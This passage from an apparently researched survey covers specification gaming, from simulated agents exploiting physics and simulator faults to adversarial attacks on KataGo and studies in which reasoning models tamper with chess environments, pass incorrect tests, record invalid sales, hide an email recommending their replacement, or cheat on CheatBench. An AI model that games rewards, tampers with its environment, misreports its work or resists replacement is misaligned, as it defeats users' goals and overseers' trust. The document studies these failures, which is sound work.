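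Dharna and colleagues regard the ramp trick and box surfing as failures to produce the kind of strategies the designers wanted, but Baker and colleagues reported box surfing as part of the sequence of strategies that the two teams of agents developed in response to each other. A physics fault can be part of a genuine contest if both sides can respond to it, although a strategy that depends on the fault would be useless to a real robot.

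### A Doom simulator without fireballs

The hide-and-seek simulator was coded by hand, but Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a neural network to imitate a game, then trained an agent inside the imitation. A learned simulator can save a lot of computing time if the original game is slow to run.

The experiment used a scenario from VizDoom, a version of the shooting game *Doom* made for research. The agent has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters on the far side of a room. It earns 1 point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the agent's average score over 100 games is above 750.

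Ha and Schmidhuber proceeded as follows:

1. They recorded 10,000 games in which an agent acted at random.
2. They trained one network to compress each picture into 64 numbers.
3. They trained a second network to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones and the agent's action, and to predict whether the agent would die.
4. They trained a very small agent, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, to survive as long as possible in this predicted world.
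5. They tested the agent in the real game.

In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. If a fireball did begin to form, the agent could sometimes make it disappear by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game.

The simulator had learned only from random play, so its predictions could be badly wrong in situations that random play rarely reached. The agent also received the second network's internal state as part of its observations, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This access made the simulator's errors much easier to find.

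Adding randomness to the simulator made its errors harder to exploit. The second network gives probabilities for several possible futures, such as a monster firing or holding still. Raising a setting called the temperature makes the simulator choose unlikely futures more often, while at a low temperature it almost always chooses the most likely one. With the usual formula, an event that has a 2 percent chance at a temperature of 1 would almost never happen at 0.1 and would happen about 5 percent of the time at 1.3.

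They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The figures after ± show how much scores varied:

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random actions scored 210 in *Doom* itself, so the agents trained at the two lowest temperatures did no better than random there, despite nearly perfect scores in the simulator. Anyone choosing an agent by simulator score alone would have picked the one with the lowest score of the five in the real game.

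At a temperature of 0.1, the simulator's monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, because firing was never the most likely next event. The agent could get an almost perfect score without learning to dodge, so its failure in the real game came from the simulator's settings rather than from an exploit it had found.

At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the real game. Fireballs moved unpredictably and sometimes killed the agent for no apparent reason. The agent trained at this setting got the best score in the real game, well above the 820 that then led a public scoreboard. At 1.30, the simulator was so hard that the agent learned less, though it also played more cautiously and its scores varied less.

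The agent trained successfully in the simulator even though the simulator did not accurately track the number of monsters in the room. The harmful errors were the ones that raised the agent's score.

Adding randomness made the simulator safer to train in, but it did not correct the predictions, and the researchers needed the real game to find the best temperature. For harder tasks, they proposed a more thorough repair. The agent would play the real game, the researchers would retrain the simulator on the new recordings, and the agent would then train in the improved version. The recordings would add examples of the situations the agent had learned to seek out. The researchers did not need this for *Doom*, because a single round had already solved the task.

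### The walker that stayed off its feet

When simulated robots learn to walk, each attempt usually ends if the robot falls. In a common test, a roughly human-shaped robot has to move forward as fast as possible, and it counts as fallen if its torso drops below a certain height.

Ending an attempt when the robot falls saves computing time and makes the robot's good steps easier to identify. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every second of walking and loses half a point for every second it spends thrashing on the ground. If it walks for 10 seconds, falls, and thrashes for 20 more, its total is 0, so the learning algorithm receives no net reward for the walking. If the attempt ends at the fall, the total is 10.

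DQN's builders ended a training game whenever the agent lost a life, even if it had lives left, so that it would learn to avoid dying. According to Machado and colleagues, later work found that this could make an agent play worse, and they recommended ending training games only when the game itself was over.

In 2024, Batra and colleagues deliberately removed the fall cutoff while using PPGA, an algorithm that looks for many different ways of moving instead of a single best one. They described each way of walking by the proportion of time each foot touched the ground, from 0 for never to 1 for always. They assumed that both feet could not be at 0 together, since walking seemed to require putting a foot down.

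When the researchers removed the cutoff, the robot immediately fell over. They told Dharna and colleagues that it then learned to push itself forward with its hips while holding its torso and hands in the air. Both feet had values close to 0. An evolutionary algorithm had earlier found a similar solution for a six-legged robot, which flipped upside down to move without its feet touching the ground.

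Removing the cutoff exposed a movement the simulated body had always been capable of. Whether it counts as specification gaming depends on what the builders wanted. Sliding on its hips is a failure for a robot that has to walk upright, but Batra and colleagues wanted to see what PPGA would find without the cutoff, and it found a movement they had thought impossible.

The builders had added the cutoff mainly to make training easier and use less computation, but it had also been the only rule in the test that made the robot stay upright and use its feet.

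## Patching superhuman Go programs, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, researchers trained an agent specifically to find faults in another player, whereas agents that exploit a simulator usually come across its faults while learning something else. They chose KataGo, the program with the small extra reward for larger wins, because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. After KataGo's developers patched the weaknesses, the researchers attacked the patched versions.

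David Wu, who created KataGo, had already repaired several weaknesses by hand. One involved ladders, a tactic beginners learn early. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture and the other has only one way to escape each time, so the chase runs diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves. Neural networks often misjudge how it will end, so Wu added separate code that works out ladders and passes the answer to the network. Wang, Gleave and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that a repair like this is possible only if someone already knows about the weakness.

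### Training a player to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues wanted a way to find weaknesses that nobody knew about. They trained adversarial policies, which are players trained to beat one particular opponent by exploiting its weaknesses. KataGo had learned from self-play, but the attackers learned as follows:

1. The researchers froze a copy of KataGo, so that it could not learn from its defeats.
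2. A new, much smaller network with random settings played against it. The network learned only from its own moves, because its task was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.
3. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. The attacker began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one when it was winning more than half its games.

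The third step is the main difference from an ordinary search. Minimax avoids setting any trap that a good player would see. The attacker instead assumes that KataGo will reply as it normally does, so it can set a trap that would fail against almost anyone else.

The researchers measured computation in GPU-days, each equal to one day of running a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor. They estimated that KataGo's strongest network at the time had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days to train.

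### Passing too early

The first attacker took 20.4 GPU-days to train, or 0.13 percent of KataGo's training total. It won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, when KataGo is roughly as strong as a weak professional.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree which stones are "dead", meaning that the opponent could certainly capture them, and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these experiments removed dead stones only from territory that was provably safe. Players scored a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point in a region that touched only their stones.

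The attacker took one corner and scattered a few stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. In this invented example, the attacker has 30 stones around a corner with 30 empty points, plus 10 stray stones. KataGo has 50 stones, and the remaining 241 points are empty but touch stray stones:

| | Attacker | KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the players first remove the stray stones | 60 | 301 |
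| Score under the computer rules | 70 | 50 |

If KataGo passes before its territory is safe, the attacker passes too and wins. KataGo could have avoided this by playing on, but in a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network still estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 percent.

Critics objected that KataGo had lost on a technicality, since a person might also have passed in these positions. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off the optional settings that make KataGo play by human conventions. KataGo had trained under several rule sets, including the computer rules used in these games, and its network received the current rules as input, so it made a real mistake in the game it was playing.

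The objection is stronger as a point about practical importance, because people normally run KataGo with search. The attacker could not exploit KataGo once it searched at least 32 positions (called "visits") per move.

The researchers patched KataGo by forbidding it to pass while it had a legal move outside its own provably safe territory. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. The patched program won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when both used search, so the patch weakened its play only slightly.

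But the patch created a new weakness. Go has local standoffs called seki, in which whoever plays first loses stones. A sensible player leaves the area alone and eventually passes. The patched KataGo could not pass, so it had to play there and lose its stones. This predicament, called zugzwang, normally doesn't arise in Go because players can pass. In one position, the unpatched program passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched one would have lost by 25.5.

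Another attacker learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the patched KataGo consistently but lost to the unpatched version, which is good evidence that the patch caused this weakness.

### The group that formed a ring

The researchers then repeated the whole attack on the patched program. This took 2,223 GPU-days, just under 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, and produced a very different attacker.

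In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A cyclic group is one that forms a ring and connects back to itself. Such groups are rare in normal games, but the attacker produced them regularly:

1. It built a small group and let KataGo surround it, which formed the ring.
2. It gradually surrounded the ring from outside.
3. It filled the ring's remaining liberties and captured it before KataGo defended.

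For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent. It often detected the danger only one move before the capture, when it was too late. Wang and colleagues thought that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found the moves that would have saved the ring.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's wins against patched KataGo | Attacker's wins against unpatched KataGo |
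|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 97.3% |
| 1 million | not reported | 82% |
| 10 million | not reported | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so either could easily be off by ten percentage points. The researchers estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players when it searched 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million can take more than an hour, even on expensive home equipment.

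The patch against early passing revealed this weakness indirectly. It blocked an easier way to win, so the attacker had to find another, as the hiders did when walls stopped them from running away. The unpatched KataGo lost just as often, so the patch did not cause the weakness.

Wu suggested that KataGo counts the same liberties more than once. Information spreads through the network from stone to stone, and in a ring it may go all the way round without the network detecting that it is back where it started. If a ring had five liberties and the network counted each three times, KataGo would treat it as having 15 and leave it undefended.

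The researchers found some support for this idea by changing a single stone to break a ring. This hardly affected the real position, but many versions of KataGo evaluated it very differently. The ring shape clearly matters, although the experiment doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice.

Searching more positions helped KataGo, but not reliably. In eight of ten positions where it had made the losing move after searching 1,600 positions, it found a winning move after searching 500,000. But the attacker had also trained against deeper searches and learned to set traps that took more moves to complete. In five positions from the attacker's wins against KataGo searching a million positions, KataGo still chose a losing move after searching one billion.

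### Stronger than professionals, weaker than beginners

The attacker was a poor Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The team also let the public play against it on the KGS Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

These results form a circle. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Earlier research had suggested that such circles become less common in Go as players improve.

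KataGo therefore played excellently on average but terribly in the worst case, against the opponents that are hardest for it. A rating measures how a player does against the opponents it usually meets. Self-play improves KataGo against copies of itself, which share its blind spots and are not specifically trained to trap a ring. In theory, an idealised version of self-play would lead to an unbeatable strategy, but real training can stop far short of that.

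The attackers had unusual advantages. They could query KataGo's network about any position, and the successful cyclic attacker played about a million training games against opponents that were not updated after losing. A human professional would presumably have noticed the tactic after seeing it a few times.

But anyone can download KataGo, so anyone with enough computing power can have the same access. The attacker also beat programs it had never trained against, winning 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a beginner would normally win no games against either program.

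Access to the network helped the researchers discover the weakness, but people could use the attack without it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games by hand against a KataGo-based bot that people outside the team ran on KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would expect to beat any opponent. Other players reproduced the attack against several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

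### Teaching KataGo about rings

Wu could not simply forbid rings, as the researchers had forbidden early passes, because a ring is sometimes safe, so he tried to train KataGo to tell safe rings from dangerous ones. In December 2022, he began starting about 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. He spent hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties.

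This worked well against the existing attacker. *Early adversarial training*, another of the project's pages, reports that by May 2023 KataGo beat that attacker in 94 percent of games without any search. With a search of 1,600 positions, KataGo won all 400 test games.

Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved KataGo. The attacker won 47 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions and 17.5 percent when it searched 100,000. The attacker still captured rings, but it now built them near the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

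Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest with later versions. By then, Wu had added positions that online players had discovered, and a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games started from prepared positions. The table includes one result, the 27 percent, from the project's page *Positional adversarial training*:

| KataGo network | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
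|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The last two rows involve different attackers, so they do not show that KataGo got worse between December and May. Wu added positions from the first two attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but the researchers still trained another cyclic attacker that beat the May network.

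The gift attack did not use rings. It exploited a strange habit of KataGo's, offering two stones for nothing:

1. The attacker prepares a group that KataGo should be able to capture.
2. KataGo plays next to it and lets the attacker take two stones.
3. KataGo now needs to take one stone back, but the superko rule forbids it because this would repeat an earlier position on the board.
4. The attacker uses the extra move to make its group permanently safe.

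In one game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning had reached 98 percent by move 24, but it made such gifts on moves 344 and 366 and lost by 10.5 points. KataGo's network receives information about which moves the superko rule forbids, so it should have been able to account for the repetition. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule.

The training on cyclic positions did not cover this habit of giving stones away, and probably did not cause it, since it gave KataGo no obvious reason to do so. The gift attack was less dangerous than the cyclic attacks because it worked less well when KataGo searched more. Pelrine reproduced it by hand only when KataGo considered a single position per move, and several human attempts at 256 and 512 positions failed.

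People had more success with the large ring. Pelrine used it to beat KataGo's December network after only two failed attempts, with the network searching 4,096 positions per move. An earlier cyclic attack on the same network had taken more than 20 attempts, even though it was then searching only 512 positions per move.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

One possible explanation for these failures was that KataGo had seen too few attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round of KataGo's training, 18 percent of its games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. The attacker's share was far larger than in Wu's training because the researchers were willing to lose some ordinary playing strength.

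Each version of KataGo soon beat the attacker from the previous round in over 95 percent of games when KataGo searched 256 positions. It also kept its defences against older attackers. But after the ninth repair, the researchers trained the attacker again, and it won 42 percent of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The attacker's total training used 26 percent as much computing power as KataGo's.

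The attacks from different rounds looked much alike to a human player. They all captured a ring, and differed mainly in its size, its position and the stones inside it. KataGo did not seem to learn the general lesson connecting them, which people can learn from a short explanation.

The researchers also trained a separate attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds. Using less than 5 percent of KataGo's computing power, it won 81 percent of games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo searched 512 positions. It won only 4 percent when KataGo searched 4,096, and further training helped little. The unrepaired KataGo had been much easier to beat when it searched more deeply, so the nine rounds had provided some protection.

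The project's page *Iterated adversarial training* describes another attacker that placed its first stone on move 9. Changing one of KataGo's settings for passing was enough to defeat it. The researchers expected that an attacker trained against the new setting would have found another way to win.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which process the board by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so it might recognise a ring as a whole.

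Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, using only games it played against itself. They estimated that it matched top human players when it searched 32,768 positions, and it won two of three games against professionals. After further training, the cyclic attacker beat it in 78 percent of games when the program searched 65,536 positions. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against the program, won 2.5 percent of games when the program searched 512 positions.

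This is strong evidence that convolutional networks are not the only cause. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, had suspected them but withdrew the idea after seeing the result. The commenter now thought the attacks looked more like a horizon problem, in which the disaster is too far ahead for the network to detect. The longer traps that the first cyclic attacker learned fit this explanation, but it doesn't explain why rings in particular cause so much trouble.

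Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn the skills it lacks. They did not test this by training a program another way. The transformer also had only 563 GPU-days of training, far less than KataGo, and they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would judge rings correctly.

### How much the patches helped

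The patches made KataGo harder to beat. Each one protected KataGo against the attack that had prompted it, at least when KataGo used some search, and new attacks took more computing power to train. The original cyclic attacker had reached a 94 percent win rate against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move after about 1,200 GPU-days of training. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that reaching 90 percent against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 GPU-days of further training. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took about 18 times as much computing power as training the defences.

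These figures suggest that, with enough examples, finding an attack might eventually take more computation than anyone could manage. Tseng and colleagues think this may be possible and propose looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less computation, so that KataGo can train against many more of them.

On the less hopeful reading, KataGo learns to answer particular attacks without learning what they have in common. After training on many kinds of ring, it still lost to new ones, often to attackers that had used a small fraction of its computing power. Making attacks harder to find also gives limited protection, since a person may be able to copy an attack once somebody else has found it.

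People who use KataGo to analyse ordinary games will rarely meet a deliberate trap, and the patches make the known traps less likely to work. However, users cannot rely on the patches to stop every determined opponent from exploiting the program. Tseng and colleagues suggest that achieving this may require a different training method, or defences that keep learning while an attacker searches for a weakness.

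The newest KataGo network in their tests dates from May 2024. KataGo has continued to train since then, and its May 2026 release notes still included a request for volunteers to donate computing time. The project has also released transformer networks of its own. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, uses them and reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreads in complicated fights (*Transformers are here*).

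The announcement does not mention rings, and better analysis of ordinary games is an improvement in average performance. Tseng and colleagues cite another group's network, part convolutional and part transformer, which handled a set of cyclic positions better than a similar convolutional network but was still vulnerable. KataGo's new networks may also be harder to trick, but nobody appears to have published a test of them against a newly trained attacker.

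## Language models as players, guides and test subjects, 2022 to 2026

KataGo's network started with random settings and learned only from games of Go. In the 2020s, developers increasingly began with models pretrained on large collections of human video or text. Such a model is likely to try sensible actions from the start, which helps when rewards are rare. It can also reach faults in a game that a random beginner would hardly ever reach.

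### Minecraft items that nobody made

In Minecraft, players gather materials and turn them into tools. OpenAI wanted an agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, using the same mouse and keyboard controls as a person. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) reports that making one usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions.

To get diamonds, the player has to collect logs, cut them into planks and sticks, build a crafting table and make a wooden pickaxe. The next steps are to make a stone pickaxe, mine iron ore, build a furnace and make an iron pickaxe. The researchers trained an agent that started with random actions, and it never learned to collect logs reliably.

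Their remedy was to start from human video:

1. Hired players recorded about 2,000 hours of play, including every key press and mouse movement.
2. The researchers trained a network to work out a player's actions from the video. This is easier than choosing actions, because the network can also use the frames that come afterwards.
3. They used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos with the players' probable actions.
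4. They trained a second network, the foundation model, to imitate those actions.

Human players are idle about 35 percent of the time, but the early models trained to imitate them were often idle more than 95 percent of the time. The researchers fixed this by deleting idle frames from the training videos, and found that deleting only runs of three or more worked best.

They then trained the model further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to the diamond pickaxe. The wooden and stone items were worth 8 points in total, coal and torches 4, and the iron items 12. Diamonds and diamond pickaxes earned more points, with no limit.

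A fault in Minecraft's crafting menu can make an item appear in the player's inventory without being crafted. The item is useless, and the game does not record it as crafted, but OpenAI's reward function counted it. According to a first-hand account in Dharna and colleagues, the agent that started from the foundation model learned to collect rewards this way. It earned the same reward for a fake crafting table as for a real one, but could not use the fake one to make a pickaxe.

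The item rewards caused this behaviour, because the agent received them for having an item, whether or not it could use the item. The human video did not cause the problem, but it did not prevent it either.

A second version did not collect phantom items. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had trained it further on videos with phrases such as "new world" in their descriptions. These videos tend to show the first few minutes of a game. After this extra training, the second version made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model.

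The reward values help explain why this mattered. An agent that collects all the rewards for logs, planks, sticks and a crafting table has 4 points, even if the table is a phantom. An agent that makes real tools can continue to an iron pickaxe and earn up to 24. But an agent can only learn that the real table is better if it sometimes uses one and receives the later rewards. The researchers hypothesise that the early-game model did this often enough to learn that the phantom table was a dead end.

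The phantom items may not be the main reason the first agent did worse. Dharna and colleagues write that it failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe, but the 2022 paper reports that it learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces. The agent's reward of about 13 fits the 2022 paper's account, since the rewards for the wooden and stone items and the iron ore add up to 12. According to that paper, the agent got no further because the foundation model was so unlikely to smelt iron that the agent had almost no successes to learn from.

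The early-game agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80 percent of games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Human players with the same goal made them in 57 and 12 percent of games. The researchers had picked this version because it eventually did better in preliminary tests than one trained on recordings of house-building, so its resistance to phantom items seems to have been a lucky side effect.

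Another fix was meant to stop reinforcement learning from erasing skills the foundation model had learned from human play. The agent could forget how to use a furnace before it had any iron to smelt, so the researchers penalised it for moving too far from the pretrained policy, and gradually reduced the penalty to about 14 percent of its original strength. Without the penalty, even the early-game agent never obtained anything beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

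The rewards for coal and torches were less successful. The researchers included them because people find these items useful, but the agent rarely burned the coal to smelt iron or placed the torches.

### An imaginary Oracle

The Minecraft agent learned by imitating human video. Klissarov and colleagues instead used a pretrained language model to judge what an agent had achieved. They tested their method, Motif, on NetHack, the dungeon game in which agents trained to maximise the score had stayed on the early levels.

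*Motif* (2023) describes how the researchers gave the language model Llama 2 pairs of short messages from the game and asked which suggested more progress. For example, it preferred a message about a staircase to "It's solid stone." A smaller network then learned from many such comparisons to give any message a score r. The agent's extra reward was:

extra reward = r / N³ if r is at least the median score, and 0 otherwise

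N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. If opening a door is worth 1 the first time, it is worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third, so the agent gains little from opening more doors. The flower-watching Pokémon agent had needed a fix for a similar reason.

When the researchers removed the division by N³, the agent got stuck looking for armour and weapons. The language model rated these highly, but the agent's controls didn't let it use them.

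With the full formula, an agent trained only on the language model's judgements got a higher game score than agents trained directly on the score. It also treated its pet more as a person would. The agent trained on the score killed the pet in 99 percent of games, because this earned points, while Motif's agent did so in about 33 percent.

The researchers then combined Motif with a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. *Motif* gives a success rate of about 30 percent, and Dharna and colleagues give 40 percent. But when the researchers examined the agent's play, they found that it hardly ever left the first level.

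In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters as randomly chosen characters. The agent had learned to eat a hallucinogen and stay near a monster until the game displayed it as the Oracle. The success check used the displayed character instead of the real one. The two are the same when a player is not hallucinating, so the check could look correct in ordinary tests.

Weaker agents were unlikely to discover the flaw. To exploit it, an agent had to survive for thousands of turns until the right kind of monster appeared, kill it, eat it, and then leave another monster alone even if it attacked. If an agent did each of these four things by chance in one game out of ten, it would do all four in only one game out of 10,000. Until it did all four, it would receive no reward from the Oracle task to guide it.

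Motif's extra reward encouraged survival and fighting, which made the sequence more likely. Agents trained only on the Oracle reward did not find the exploit. Klissarov and colleagues called this "misalignment by composition", because the exploit appeared only when the two rewards were combined.

The success check was already faulty, and the extra reward exposed the fault. The researchers had also changed the controls so that the agent could eat items it was carrying, which had mostly been impossible before. *Motif* does not report whether the exploit depended on this change.

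To fix the check, the researchers counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Motif still found the Oracle, but less often. This result shows, as the original success rate could not, that the method could sometimes do the intended task.

In another experiment, they left the faulty check in place and reworded the instructions to the language model with little change in meaning. This time the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. Rewording is an unreliable repair, because nobody could have predicted from the two versions which one would lead to hallucination. Changing the check is more reliable because it removes the reward for hallucinating, whatever the wording.

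### One model, two scores

Language models can also play games directly, but they need a harness, the software that gives them observations, stores their memory and carries out their actions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness has to manage the record of a long game. Developers can improve a model's play considerably by changing how the harness does this.

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with its Provider Adapter harness.

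*When the harness decides success* (2026) compares versions of the two harnesses. Its Standard version is close to the published one, but not identical:

| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives from earlier turns | Observations and its visible replies | These and its own earlier reasoning |
| Instruction to take notes | Yes | No |
| When the record gets too long | The oldest turns disappear | The model writes a summary |

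Suppose a model works out on turn 5 that a blue switch opens a door, then walks to a part of the game where it can see neither. With the Standard harness, the model keeps this discovery only if it wrote it in a visible reply, and only until the harness drops turn 5. With the Adapter, the model receives its earlier reasoning again and can include the discovery in a summary, so it has less need to go back and test the switch again.

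The 62.7 percent score measures Astra's play with a memory system that does not depend on the provider, so ARC Prize uses it for like-for-like comparisons. The 99.9 percent score measures Astra with context-management features that OpenAI designed. It better shows what the complete system can do, but comparing it with another model's Standard score would be misleading.

The differences in the table concern memory, not knowledge of the games. *When the harness decides success* tested Gemini 3.8 Flash with these two harnesses and two intermediate versions to find out which differences matter. It used four games whose published scores differed by at least 20 points between the two harnesses. Choosing these games makes the effects easier to study, but the results cannot show how much the scores differ in a typical game or which change helped Astra.

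Other developers have dealt with long records by dividing up the work. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a harness from Symbolica AI in which a top-level agent gives tasks to other agents and never acts in the game itself. The other agents send back short summaries, so the top-level agent's record grows slowly. The harness solved all three games that were public at the time, though that is a small test of whether it would work on new ones.

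### Tampering with a chess game

A harness may also give a model access to files and programs, so it can do more than make legal moves. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research reported that some reasoning models (language models trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer) tampered with a chess environment when their task was to win.

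*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* points out that the main limitation is the single, artificial setting. The results show that models can behave this way, but give little indication of how often they would in ordinary work.

Chess tests can also leave it unclear what the user wants. If the instructions require a win against an opponent the model cannot beat, the model may treat outside help as part of the task. In *CHEATBENCH*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this using another chess test, which Dean Valentine had published that September. The original instructions said the test would measure the ability to beat the best current chess algorithms. Phan and colleagues changed this one sentence to refer to playing chess with other players.

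They ran 20 games for each version and counted those in which the model used a chess engine it had found on the system:

| Model | Original sentence | Changed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30% | 0% |

Most of the behaviour therefore depended on the wording. But Astra still used the engine in three of the 20 games with the clearer instructions, so an impossible goal doesn't explain every case. Phan and colleagues did not repeat Palisade's experiment, whose results may depend on wording more or less than theirs did.

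### Eight ways to score without doing the job

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tested a wider range of situations. Kei Nishimura-Gasparian, Robert McCarthy and David Lindner built eight settings, most of which resemble office work or programming more than games:

| Setting | What counted as specification gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Giving a rating link to unfriendly customers less often |
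| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose instructions were missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommended a replacement for the assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Programming, easy and hard (two settings) | Submitting code that passed every test, including an incorrect one |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer after being told that it would score well |
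| Multiple choice, action rewarded | Choosing a misaligned action linked to a high reward |

In the customer service and email settings, a single action is weak evidence of gaming because a model might leave out a link by accident, so the researchers compared two conditions. For example, if a model withheld the link from 40 percent of unfriendly customers and 10 percent of friendly ones, its rate of gaming would be the difference, 30 percent.

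All the leading models gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

The researchers also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model gamed more often in every pair, by a relative increase of between 32 and 170 percent. A rise from 20 to 54 percent of attempts, for example, would be an increase of 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the programming settings and 43 percent in the others.

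Some of this increase may reflect the newer models' greater ability. The earlier models had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings, and a model must be able to complete a task in some way before it can game it. Weaker NetHack agents had missed the imaginary Oracle for a similar reason. The researchers also could not tell whether the models had learned specific exploits during training or a general style of reasoning that made exploits more likely.

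Letting a model reason for longer had a smaller effect. All six models in this comparison gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Both Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning, so more reasoning did not always increase gaming.

The researchers tested two remedies. The first gave a model an honest alternative to gaming an impossible task, such as skipping it or giving up. In data entry, this reduced gaming to 7 percent for Grok and below 3 percent for every other model. It worked less well in programming. Averaged over the three settings with impossible tasks, it greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but gaming by the others stayed the same or rose slightly.

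The second remedy was an instruction not to use the particular exploit. Gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting and fell less in programming. Every model improved except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In ordinary use, this remedy has the same weakness as Wu's ladder code for KataGo, because somebody has to know about the exploit before they can forbid it.

Several of the settings are ambiguous. A model that picks a wrong answer after learning that the grader will reward it may be gaming the test, or it may have concluded that the user wants that answer. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed ambiguities, but note that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed the test. This suggests that the intended behaviour was recognisable, though it does not show that every model understood the task the same way.

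### CheatBench

Phan and colleagues tried to make the expected behaviour clearer in CheatBench, which most of them built at the Center for AI Safety. Each of its agent tasks has three parts:

- a situation that calls for honest work, such as a job interview or a tournament
- a clue that points to a way of cheating
- a defined action that counts as cheating

In most tasks, the agent cheats if it opens material it should not use, such as another candidate's submission. Merely noticing the clue does not count as cheating. Most tasks do not explicitly forbid opening the material, because the researchers wanted to test whether agents respect expectations people normally leave unstated.

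The benchmark has ten categories, including mathematics, creative writing, protein design, software engineering and board games. One category, sycophancy, works differently. It measures how far a model shifts a probability estimate towards the user's opinion or interests. The overall figure gives all ten categories equal weight:

| Agent | Overall | Chess and Go |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% |
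| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 93% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 100% |

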